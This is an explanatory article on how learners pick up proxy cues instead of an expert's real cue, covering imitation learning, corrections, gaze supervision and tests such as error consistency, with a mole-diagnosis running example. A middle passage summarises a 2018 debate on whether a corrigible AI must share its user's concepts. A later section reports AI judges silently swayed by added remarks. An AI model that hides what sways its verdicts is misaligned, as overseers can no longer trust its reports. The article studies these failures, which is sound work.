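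The training also improved how well the models learned other tasks. Given one labelled example of each category, they became more accurate in 32 of 40 tests. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that image models tend to get wrong. Before the training, one model had placed lizards close to plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals, so a lizard labelled "animal" became a more useful example.

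These results are good evidence that a more human sense of similarity helps a model generalise from a few examples, although eight of the 40 tests showed no improvement. The researchers didn't test whether it would stop a model from relying on a ruler. The method has an advantage for tacit cues, since nobody has to explain why the starfish is the odd one out. Dermatologists could make the same kind of choice among three moles, but the people in these experiments judged only everyday images. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that human judgements contain flaws that may be better left out of a technical system.

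### Choosing examples in order to teach

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who simply did a task with people who did it to show someone else what mattered. Those who were showing behaved in ways that made the goal easier to infer, even when this made their performance somewhat worse. Standard inverse reinforcement learning methods also learned more from these demonstrations, although these methods are based on the assumption that the demonstrator is only trying to do the task well.

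A dermatologist who knows that the border matters and has noticed the rulers can easily choose good teaching examples. Two photographs, one of an irregular mole without a ruler and one of a smooth mole with a ruler, separate these two cues as well as 100 photographs taken at random from the clinic.

To choose such a pair, the dermatologist must know both the cue they use and the cue the learner might use instead. People can be wrong about either. For example, a dermatologist who has never noticed the rulers won't think to look for moles without them. Sucholutsky and colleagues cite a study by Aboody and colleagues whose title states that adults "rationally decide how to teach, but misrepresent learners' beliefs".

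The other half of the task is difficult when teachers don't know which cue they use. Suppose the dermatologist believes that they judge moles by the border, but they actually compare each mole with the patient's other moles. They might collect conflict cases that separate the border from the ruler. In most of those cases, an irregular mole would probably also look unlike its neighbours, so the agent could learn to judge by the border just as easily as by the comparison the dermatologist uses.

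A teacher with a tacit cue can still label a conflict case correctly when one comes up. Developers who know about a proxy can create conflict cases. For example, they can place rulers beside moles at random and ask the dermatologist to label the photographs. This works even if nobody can describe the dermatologist's cue, as long as the ruler doesn't sway the dermatologist. But it covers only the proxies that someone has thought of.

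### Must the learner share the teacher's concepts?

The evidence on similarity raises a question about what a learner needs in order to generalise correctly. One view is that it must divide up the world as its teacher does. The other is that it only has to reach the right judgements, by whatever route. Wei Dai, Paul Christiano and Alex Zhu argued about this in 2018 on the forum LessWrong, under Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*

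Dai used *corrigible* to mean, roughly, that an AI is helpful to its user and keeps the user in control. Christiano had proposed training such a system by having people break tasks into small pieces, because a large and complicated input might manipulate its reader. Dai objected that this would lose tacit knowledge. A skilled translator may need to see a whole sentence to use what they know, and the same may be true of someone trying to understand what another person wants. Christiano had already accepted that breaking up tasks would sacrifice some abilities. Dai later added a note that Christiano used "corrigibility" in a different sense, which didn't require the AI to understand its user as well as a person would.

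Zhu, who posted as zhukeepa, took the argument further. A safe assistant has to recognise which actions would greatly affect what its user values, so that it can check with the user first. It must learn this from examples and then apply it in new situations. Zhu argued that it can do so reliably only if it represents the world as the user does. Zhu also argued that a system built very differently from a human brain could acquire those representations only by becoming much more intelligent than the user, who could then no longer trust it.

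One of Zhu's examples is a socially awkward friend who brings slips of paper with clever replies to a date and reads from them. It's easy to explain that this is a bad idea, and the friend will stop. But it's hard to convey the general reason, which would also prevent the friend's next mistake. Each correction removes one wrong behaviour without teaching the intended concept.

Christiano replied that such examples show how much people know without being able to say it, but don't show that an AI needs human representations to be safe, since there are other ways to generalise reliably. Christiano agreed that AI systems would probably generalise differently from people, so thought safety shouldn't depend on predicting in detail how they would generalise. An AI can make mistakes about what its user values without working against the user. It can also recognise many of the most serious decisions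 by simple signs, such as whether an action is irreversible or uses a lot of resources.

Zhu then narrowed the claim to AIs with sufficiently open-ended tasks. These need to generalise as people do, but an AI that plays Go or proves theorems doesn't. By the end, Zhu and Christiano disagreed mainly about how often a well-meaning AI would make a subtle but catastrophic mistake. Christiano thought such mistakes would be quite rare, while Zhu expected them by default. Neither had data to settle the question. The wider argument has continued, for example in Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*.

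The mathematics of teaching risk supports Christiano on one point, which is that a learner needs to preserve the distinctions that affect the teacher's judgement but can do so with different concepts. Suppose a dermatologist gives equal weight to irregular borders and irregular colours, and a learner perceives only the sum of the two. The learner has neither of the dermatologist's concepts, but its teaching risk is zero, because its worldview erases only the difference between them, which doesn't affect the dermatologist's judgement. The network that could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, for example, had no human concept to share.

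But matching the teacher's judgements in the training cases isn't enough either, since a model that uses the ruler matches 98% of them. For a narrow task, developers can reduce the uncertainty by testing the model in each kind of clinic where doctors will use it. Zhu's argument is stronger for a general assistant, because nobody can list every situation it will meet, and shared concepts would give people some reason to expect agreement in cases they haven't foreseen. Christiano's alternative is for the AI to be cautious and consult its user about serious decisions. The AI wouldn't need to share all of the user's concepts, but it would still have to recognise a serious decision that looks unlike any in its training.

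## What corrections and pointing out the cue add

Demonstrations cover only the situations the teacher gets into. The learner's own mistakes lead it into other situations, so engineers often let it act and have the teacher correct it. The corrections show the learner what to do where it goes wrong, but not why. A teacher who knows the cue can add the reason by pointing at the cue, naming it or measuring it for the learner.

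### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

The standard procedure is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

1. The teacher does the task, and a policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The policy does the task itself, mistakes included.
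3. The teacher labels each situation the policy reached with the action they would have taken there.
4. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In one test, a person demonstrated how to steer a kart around a video-game track that floats in space. A policy trained only on the person's laps kept falling off, however many laps it learned from, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, which added one lap per round, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only on the teacher's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles because the teacher always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger fixed this too, by collecting labels for the moments when Mario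 was stuck.

A short calculation shows why such mistakes are costly. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, and a cloned policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in situations the teacher visited. In the worst case, one error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it gets every remaining step wrong. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}\le T^2\varepsilon$$

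With DAgger, the bound is roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total task loss if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the task loss is the number of mistakes, $u$ is at most 1. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are then 10 mistakes for cloning and 0.1 for DAgger. But if nobody can undo a wrong action, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

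In DAgger's bound, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best policy available to the learner, and corrections can't reduce it. The two-armed robot that couldn't see its block would still choose the wrong arm half the time, even if the operator corrected every wrong reach. The corrections wouldn't teach it to lean over and look either, because the operator doesn't need to.

The Mario experiment had a similar mismatch. The teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner received only features of the screen and its own recent actions. Even with DAgger, Mario covered an average of about 3,000 units in stages 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The missing information and the learner's very simple model may each explain part of the shortfall.

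### When recorded demonstrations are enough

Corrections are hard work for the teacher, who may have to decide how to steer while someone else controls the car. They may also be less reliable than demonstrations when the teacher's skill depends on acting. Chick sexers, for example, did worse with photographs than with live birds they could squeeze.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three regimes according to whether a learner can do without corrections. The regime depends on whether the learner could reproduce the teacher's choices exactly, given unlimited data, and whether the teacher at least occasionally visits every situation the learner will reach. If the teacher does, the learner is in any situation at most $C$ times as often as the teacher, for some number $C$. The last column uses the same 100-step task, with $C=10$ in the middle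 row.

| Regime | Can the learner match the teacher exactly? | Does the teacher visit the learner's situations? | What the learner needs | Most mistakes from cloning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Doesn't matter | Enough demonstrations | 0 |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if rarely | Demonstrations and a simulator | 1 |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | Corrections from the teacher | 10 |

In the Goldilocks regime, the developers run the policy in a simulator to find out which situations it gets into, then adjust the training on the recorded demonstrations to match. Spencer and colleagues prove that this can keep mistakes proportional to $T$, as DAgger does, without further help from the teacher. They suspect that many real tasks fall in this regime. But a very skilled teacher may push a task into the Hard regime, because a driver who never drifts towards the edge of the track doesn't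 show how to get back.

Spencer and colleagues also dispute the usual explanation of causal confusion. They argue that a learner that observes everything the teacher acts on will find the right rule if it has enough varied data and a flexible enough model. On this view, a car keeps braking because it has just braked only when its data or model is too limited, and its errors happen to fall where they do the most harm. This fits the brake-light example, in which only two pictures in 200 separated the road from the light. A developer with a finite set of recordings still faces the problem.

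They found that ordinary cloning solved the standard benchmarks for imitation learning, which puts those benchmarks in the Easy regime. A method's success on them is therefore weak evidence that it would work on harder tasks.

### Twenty corrected photographs

The regimes describe how mistakes build up over a sequence of actions. Labelling moles involves no such sequence, because the label on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Corrections can still fail in mole labelling, but for a different reason.

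Suppose the model that relies on rulers labels 1,000 new photographs from the original clinic, and the dermatologist corrects its mistakes. The dermatologist makes about 20 corrections, since 2% of the photographs are conflict cases. After retraining, the model labels all 1,000 correctly. It may now rely on the border, or it may still rely on the ruler and have memorized the 20 corrected photographs as exceptions. If it still relies on the ruler, it will make about 20 mistakes on the next 1,000 photographs and still fail at the clinic without rulers.

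Giving the corrections more weight only partly solves the problem. If each of the 20 counts 49 times, together they weigh as much as the 980 ordinary photographs, and the ruler no longer predicts the label. A small model would then have to use the border. A large network could still memorise the 20 pictures, so it needs more conflict cases that differ from one another.

A correction contains the right answer but not the cue behind it. When the dermatologist changes "suspicious" to "harmless", the reason could be the smooth border, the even colour or the resemblance to the patient's other moles.

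### Detecting a correction that doesn't fit

A learner can at least check whether any cue it has would explain a correction. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed such a check for robot arms in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot scores each movement by a weighted sum of known features, such as the cup's height above the table, and infers the weights $\theta$ from what people do. Most methods fix the person's reliability, $\beta$, in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights. If people seem to act almost at random under every possible weighting, the likely explanation is that they care about something the robot's features leave out. The robot can therefore raise a flag when

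$$\arg\max_{\beta}\, b(\beta\mid\theta)<\tau\quad\text{for every weighting }\theta$$

Here $b$ is the robot's belief after the person's input, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the designer chooses. The robot can then ask for clarification or disregard the input.

For a push on a moving arm, this calculation is too slow, so they use a shortcut:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

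The person's push is $u$, and $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Suppose the arm has seven joints, so $k$ is 7, $\lambda$ is 1 and the push has a squared size of 10. If the person pushes almost straight down to lower the cup, the gentlest equivalent push might have a squared size of 9, which gives a confidence of 3.5. If the person twists the cup upright and lowers it slightly, a push of squared size 1 might have lowered it just as much. The confidence is then 0.39, because lowering the cup accounts for little of the effort.

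The robot estimates how confident it is that its features explain a correction, and adjusts its weights less when they probably don't. This prevents it from learning the wrong thing, but doesn't teach it what the person meant. In a study with 12 people, a robot arm carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and the participants corrected it by hand. When the robot's features left out the property being corrected, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up closer to the desired movement than one that adjusted fully to every correction. When the features included that property, there was no detectable difference between the two.

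Another experiment exposed a more serious weakness. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot's features included distance from a laptop but not distance from the person. From one starting position, the robot's confidence was low, as it should have been. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and for these the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. Distance from the laptop was a proxy for distance from the person, so the check needs conflict cases as much as ordinary training does. Similarly, if a model's only feature were the presence of a ruler, the check would flag nothing unusual in 98% of the dermatologist's labels.

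Low confidence can also have a harmless cause. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but lowering it at once was better under the robot's formula. Single demonstrations therefore looked unreliable, although the robot learned the right weights from all 12 together.

### Teaching the missing feature

Once a robot has flagged a correction, it can ask the person to teach it the feature it lacks. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), the person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network learns a quantity that falls steadily along each of these paths, and the robot adds this quantity to its list of features. In the extended version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022),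 participants taught good features this way and found the procedure intuitive. The person provides movements instead of descriptions, so the method may suit someone who can rank situations but can't say what they have in common.

Teaching features separately isn't always the best use of the teacher's time. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared this approach with a method that learns directly from several kinds of feedback. The direct method did better whenever a feature was missing, even though the feature-teaching method received ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature. A simulated teacher gave all the feedback, so the comparison doesn't show which method real people would find easier.

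Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from whatever lies beside the laptop. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, therefore let the teacher correct the scene instead. The teacher moves objects until the robot's original movement is acceptable. Because the robot repeats the same movement each time, only the moved objects can explain why it became acceptable.

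The researchers tested this with a cup next to a laptop, where only the laptop mattered. When they corrected the robot's path, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop, one model learned to avoid roughly the right area, two others avoided too wide an area, and the older feature-teaching method failed. The researchers generated the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study. The idea is promising because each edit creates a conflict case, much like taking the ruler out of a photograph. The teacher doesn't have to describe the cue but must move the right object and leave the others in place.

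Robots can also ask about features they already have. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, observe that people who care about a feature keep it fairly constant across demonstrations. If a feature varies a lot, the person either doesn't care about it or forgot to attend to it. Their robot tells the person it is uncertain about such a feature, for example distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.

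Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. Depending on the condition, the robot named the uncertain feature, showed a movement based on what it had learned so far, or only asked for more demonstrations. The quality of the robot's choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when it named the feature, but fell by 0.016 when it showed a movement and by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations. The gain is small but statistically clear. Part of it may come from the training method, which gave the feature extra weight only when the robot had named it. The experimenters also made sure that the robot always named the right feature.

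This method would probably miss a proxy cue. If the teacher avoids a person who always stands beside the laptop, the distance to the laptop will hardly vary, so the robot will have no reason to ask about it.

### Pointing at the cue

People usually look at what they are using, so their gaze can point out a cue without any extra work. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tracked people's eyes during 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They turned the gaze into a mask over each image, bright where the person looked at about that time and dark elsewhere. Training then minimises

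$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{gaze}}$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{action}}$ is the usual measure of how far the network's actions differ from the person's. $\mathcal L_{\text{gaze}}$ is the difference between the mask and a map of how strongly the network responds to each part of the image, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. Once trained, the network doesn't need an eye tracker.

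The researchers also tested the games with an on-screen symbol showing the previous action, which de Haan and colleagues had used to produce causal confusion. They compared GABRIL with six other methods that use gaze and with OREO, which randomly hides whole objects during training. The table shows the average improvement over ordinary cloning for GABRIL and its closest rivals.

| Method | Ordinary games | Games showing the previous action |
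|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO (no gaze) | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD (gaze) | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GRIL (gaze) | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| GMD and GABRIL together | 22.7% | 32.7% |

Gaze helped most when there was an obvious distraction. With the symbol on the screen, GABRIL beat ordinary cloning in 14 of the 15 games. But in 11 games it still scored lower than ordinary cloning did without the symbol. A developer who knows about a distraction should therefore remove it if possible, as the researchers did when they cropped the surgeons' ink out of the mole photographs.

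In the driving tests, GABRIL raised the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on routes with new weather and lighting, more than any other method tested. The researchers trained only one model per method, so chance may account for some of the differences. Their headline figure of 179% for Atari compares GABRIL's improvement over cloning with the other methods' improvements, and doesn't mean scores nearly tripled.

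A mask, like any record of gaze, shows where a person looked but not which property they were looking at. It could therefore steer the mole model away from the ruler, but it couldn't teach the model to use the mole's border rather than its colour. A region that a dermatologist outlines by hand could replace the gaze mask in the formula, but it would have the same limitation. The GABRIL paper also notes that the method doesn't address cues that are spread over time, such as a driver's tendency to keep doing what they were just doing.

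A verbal reason can be more specific. "The border is irregular" rules out colour, but a model can use this only if something in its input or training corresponds to those words. One solution is to measure the border and add the measurement as an input. This can also change which cue gains more weight during training. In the earlier two-weight model, if the measurement made the border's signal as strong as the ruler's, the border would outweigh the ruler from the start.

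If the teacher can add only a few features, Haug and colleagues suggest adding, in each round, the available feature that most reduces the teaching risk. The learner then copies the teacher again with the new feature. With the earlier weights of 0.8 for the border and 0.6 for growth, a model that has neither should get the border first, because adding growth would lower the risk only to 0.8. In simulated grid worlds, this method worked much better than adding features at random and almost as well as trying out every feature on a simulated learner, which took far longer. But the method, like the risk itself, requires weights that a teacher with a tacit cue doesn't know.

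### Testing a stated cue before training on it

All these methods can make a model worse if the teacher points at the wrong thing. The ball-catchers confidently described a gaze pattern they had not followed, and radiologists looked straight at a gorilla without reporting it. GABRIL's designers acknowledge that even experts can get distracted, and they discarded recordings in which the player was distracted. If a dermatologist names the border as the cue but actually compares the mole with its neighbours, developers could train a model to focus on the border even though the labels depend on that comparison.

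Developers should therefore treat a stated cue as a hypothesis. To test the border, they could take 40 photographs and make a copy of each with only the outline smoothed or roughened. The dermatologist would label all 80 in random order. If the label changed in 30 of the pairs, the border clearly affects the dermatologist's judgement. If it changed in two, which might be no more than the dermatologist's usual inconsistency, developers who want the model to copy that judgement should not train it to concentrate on the border. The border might still be worth using if it predicts biopsy results, since a cue can be valid even when the expert doesn't use it.

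The same test works for gaze. If people look at part of the image but always act the same when it is hidden or changed, the mask shouldn't include it. If doubt remains, a smaller $\lambda$ lets the teacher's actions outweigh the pointing.

### Showing the teacher what the learner expects

A teacher can choose better examples if they can see what the learner has misunderstood. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an online study in which 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Each time the teacher picked up an object, the character moved towards the bin it predicted the teacher would choose.

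Some characters started with a strong preference for the nearest bin, which was a proxy cue for the outer objects. When a display showed teachers the character's predictions, they demonstrated more outer objects and the character learned the task better. Other characters had no information about shape, so they could never learn the outer rule. With these characters, the display didn't improve learning, and teachers provided more examples before giving up. But the teachers ended with a much more accurate idea of what the character could do. From that, a developer would know to add a feature instead of collecting more demonstrations. Everyone taught without the display first, so practice may have contributed to the improvements.

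The display also has to be easy to understand. In a second study, a real robot turned its head towards the bin it expected. Only nine of the 17 participants realised what this meant. Others thought the robot was watching them or nodding. The display improved learning only for the nine who understood it.

Merker and colleagues found no benefit from showing people the robot's own movement, and the difference in tasks may explain why. When the learner picks the wrong bin, the teacher has only two simple rules to consider, but a robot's path could be poor because of its distance from the laptop, its distance from a person, its height or the angle of the mug. The teacher can therefore see that the path is poor without knowing what to demonstrate next.

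The mole model poses the opposite difficulty, because its predictions look right in 98 out of 100 photographs. A dermatologist who saw only its labels would have to wait for a conflict case to notice the problem. A map of the areas that influenced each label could reveal it sooner by highlighting the ruler in an ordinary photograph that the model labelled correctly.

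## How to detect that a model learned the wrong cue

Suppose the mole model that relies on rulers correctly labels 980 of 1,000 new photographs from the original clinic. A model that judged the border but mislabeled a random 2% of moles would also get about 980 right. Testing on 100,000 photographs would measure the 98% more precisely, but it wouldn't show which model the developer has, because accuracy doesn't record which photographs were mislabeled. The ruler model's mistakes are all conflict cases, while the border model's are scattered across ordinary photographs.

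Other tests can show whether the model learned the wrong cue. The simplest needs only a record of which cases the teacher and the model each got right. The rest need measurements of the cues, new or edited photographs, or access to the model's internal activity.

### Comparing mistakes case by case

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called *error consistency*. It compares how often two decision makers are right or wrong on the same cases with how often this would happen by chance. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong in a share $c_{\text{exp}}$ of cases. Error consistency, $\kappa$, measures how far the observed share $c_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds that:

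$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\qquad\qquad \kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A $\kappa$ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same cases, and 0 means no more overlap than chance. Suppose the dermatologist and a model each judge 200 difficult photographs, and biopsies show that each got 150 right:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right | 120 | 30 |
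| Dermatologist wrong | 30 | 20 |

The model and the dermatologist were both right or both wrong on 140 photographs, or 70%. Chance alone would give 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%, so $\kappa$ is 0.075/0.375 = 0.2. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two accuracies are equal, as here, $\kappa$ can be read as the fraction of results copied. The overlap is as if the model copied the dermatologist's result on a fifth of the photographs and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

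The estimate is noisy. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.35 with 200 photographs, and would still run from about 0.13 to 0.27 with 1,000. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 cases, hard enough that accuracy is around 75% and never above 90%.

The biopsies matter because if the developer used the dermatologist's own labels as the truth, the dermatologist would never be wrong, and $\kappa$ would be zero whatever the model did. Unequal accuracies also limit $\kappa$. If the dermatologist is right 75% of the time and the model 95%, $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.27, even if the dermatologist also misdiagnoses every mole that the model misdiagnoses.

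A low $\kappa$ between equally accurate judges is good evidence that they work differently. A high $\kappa$ is weaker evidence that they use the same cue, because judges using different cues may both fail on blurred photographs.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that the errors of convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, overlapped with people's little more than chance would predict. In every experiment with altered images, the networks resembled one another more than people resembled one another. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, made a fairer comparison by grouping distorted images by how difficult people found them and leaving out those nobody could recognise. Models trained on images together with text resembled people most consistently across mild and severe distortion. When distortion was mild, convolutional networks came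 closer to people than vision transformers, a newer design, did. When it was severe, the convolutional networks diverged sharply from people, while the vision transformers came about as close to people as the models trained with text. No model matched people as well as people matched one another.

Klein and colleagues confirmed this gap in a reanalysis of 52 models, but found that many of the differences between models were too small to separate from noise. The 2025 study *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* suggests that unequal accuracy explains part of the gap. It found a $\kappa$ of 0.13 between networks and recordings from monkeys' brains, compared with 0.22 between the monkeys. The models in Xu's comparison, such as CLIP and BLIP, date from 2022 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about the multimodal assistants of late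 2026.

### Comparing the weights of teacher and model

If the developer has measured some cues, the lens equation can show more. It normally compares a judge with the truth, but it works just as well with the teacher's ratings $T$ and the model's ratings $M$:

$$r_{TM}=G\,R_T\,R_M+C\,\sqrt{1-R_T^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_M^2}$$

$R_T$ and $R_M$ measure how well a weighted sum of the measured cues reproduces each set of ratings. $G$ is the match between the two weighted sums, and $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the two sets of ratings that the sums leave unexplained.

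Suppose the developer has measured border, colour and diameter. The dermatologist's and the model's ratings correlate at 0.5, $R_T$ and $R_M$ are both 0.8, and $G$ is 0.5. The measured cues account for 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the correlation. The other 0.18 must equal $C$ × 0.6 × 0.6, so $C$ is 0.5. The dermatologist's and the model's ratings differ from their equations' predictions in the same direction on many of the same moles, which suggests that both respond to something the developer didn't measure.

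The dermatologist and the model need not be using the same thing. If the dermatologist knows which moles have grown, and rulers usually lie beside those moles, a model that responds to the ruler will produce the same pattern. Or both may combine the measured cues in a way that a weighted sum misses. A low $C$ is informative when the dermatologist rates repeated photographs consistently but $R_T$ is low, because the dermatologist is then probably using something the model doesn't.

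Even a high $G$ can't rule out a proxy when the cues occur together. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) compares the weights directly, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. Identical proportions give 1, unrelated weights give 0, and opposed weights give a negative number. Border-only and ruler-only weights would give 0. The developer still needs enough cases where the cues conflict to estimate the weights.

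Weller and Barkett gave ten language models 1,000 cases about the right to a fair trial from the European Court of Human Rights, each described by 45 yes-or-no cues. The cosine between a model's cue weights and those fitted to the court's decisions ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and models with weights closer to the court's were usually more accurate. The equation fitted to the court's decisions predicted them only moderately well (an area under the curve of 0.71), so the comparison leaves out much of what the judges considered.

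The second task, judging loan applications, shows that models with similar accuracy can follow different policies. On the same 600 applications, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, but their decisions matched the bank's records 52.5% and 48.3% of the time, respectively.

### Testing one cue at a time

A developer who suspects a particular proxy can test for it more directly with conflict cases. The model's *cue reliance* is the share of conflict cases in which it follows the proxy. This ranges from 0 for a model that always goes by the border to 1 for one that always goes by the ruler.

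Suppose the model follows the border in every conflict case the developer tries. If its true reliance on the ruler were 5%, the probability of such a clean record over $n$ independent cases would be $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at 59:

$$0.95^{58}\approx 0.051\qquad\qquad 0.95^{59}\approx 0.048$$

If a model handles 59 conflict cases without a failure, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that it relies on the wrong cue in less than 5% of such cases. If the model fails once, the developer needs 93 cases for the same conclusion. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a failure.

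The cases must be independent and similar to those the model will be used on, so fifty-nine edited copies of five moles would not be enough. Fifty-nine cases are also enough for only one proxy. To be 95% confident about 20 proxies at once, the developer needs about 117 clean cases for each.

The developer would have to search about 2,950 photographs from the original clinic to find 59 conflict cases, so it is easier to create them by photographing smooth moles with a ruler and irregular moles without one. The developer should report results for the two kinds separately, because a model might treat a ruler as a sign of danger without treating its absence as a sign of safety.

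With only two labels, every mistake on a conflict case looks like following the proxy. A model that judges the border but mislabels 4% of all photographs will seem to have a cue reliance of 4%, so the developer should compare the model's error rates on conflict cases and ordinary ones.

Editing a single photograph gives a cleaner comparison because the mole stays the same. As in the occlusion experiments, the developer should also erase something irrelevant of the same size, in case the model responds to traces of the editing.

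*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this sequence for text. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of a certain word, and writes code to detect each one. The program keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then takes conflict cases, where a pattern appears in a text with a different label, and checks whether the classifier gives the pattern's usual label more often than it does for texts without the pattern. Finally, another language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and the program measures how the classifier's answers change.

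One method finds patterns in the training data, then rewrites text to remove them and measures the effect on the classifier. It was tested on two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In their training data, the word "never" often accompanied contradictions. BERT used nine of the ten patterns that had passed the statistical checks, and RoBERTa used six. For classifiers of positive and negative reviews, the method found patterns in the data but none that the classifiers used, and correcting for those patterns didn't help. A link in the training data is therefore a reason to test a cue, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on it. The rewriting often removed several patterns at once, so some of the effect credited to one pattern may belong to another.

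### Hiding the answer from whoever prepares the case

Editing can test only the cues someone has thought of. Blinding can also remove signals nobody has noticed, because a person who prepares a case without knowing the answer can't give it away. Pfungst used blinding to show that the horse Clever Hans was responding to cues from his questioners.

Two assistants could photograph the same patients' moles under the same written instructions, with only one of them knowing which moles worry the dermatologist. If the model does better on the informed assistant's pictures, something in them reveals the dermatologist's opinion, such as a ruler, a closer view or better focus. Comparing the uninformed assistant's pictures with the clinic's old ones would be less conclusive, since the model might do worse on the new pictures merely because they look unfamiliar.

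Language models that grade other models' work can be swayed by reviewers' comments. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) added a reviewer's remark to the material that four AI judges had to assess. A hesitant remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work reversed an average of 11% of the judges' correct verdicts. A firm remark attributed to an expert reversed 31%. An expert's opinion is some evidence, so giving it weight isn't necessarily a mistake, but the hesitant remark provided almost no evidence. A developer who wants to know whether an AI judge agrees with human reviewers should therefore delete their comments from the material first, because the judge may simply repeat them.

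*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes a simple way to find cues that influence a model's verdict. The model compares two answers, once as they stand and once with an added sentence, such as a statement that a human wrote the first answer. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so any consistent change in the verdict comes from that sentence.

### What attribution maps miss

An *attribution map* marks the areas of an image that influenced a model's answer, so it could show the dermatologist that the model relies on the ruler. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether such maps reveal a wrong cue when nobody knows in advance which cue to look for.

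Researchers planted proxy cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a slight blur in the background. During training, each cue appeared with only one label. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to a new image switched its answer to that label more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

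When the researchers knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, maps of the faulty models highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps of sound models, which ignored the tag, also highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer who trusted the maps would have raised a false alarm. None of the four mapping methods reliably revealed the blur.

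Maps of images without the tag gave no useful warning. A map can't highlight a tag that isn't there, and although the faulty and sound models' maps differed somewhat on these images, a developer seldom has a sound model for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible proxy cues. Besides maps, the researchers tested scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, and lists of the training images that had most influenced an answer. The table gives the median ratings.

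| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
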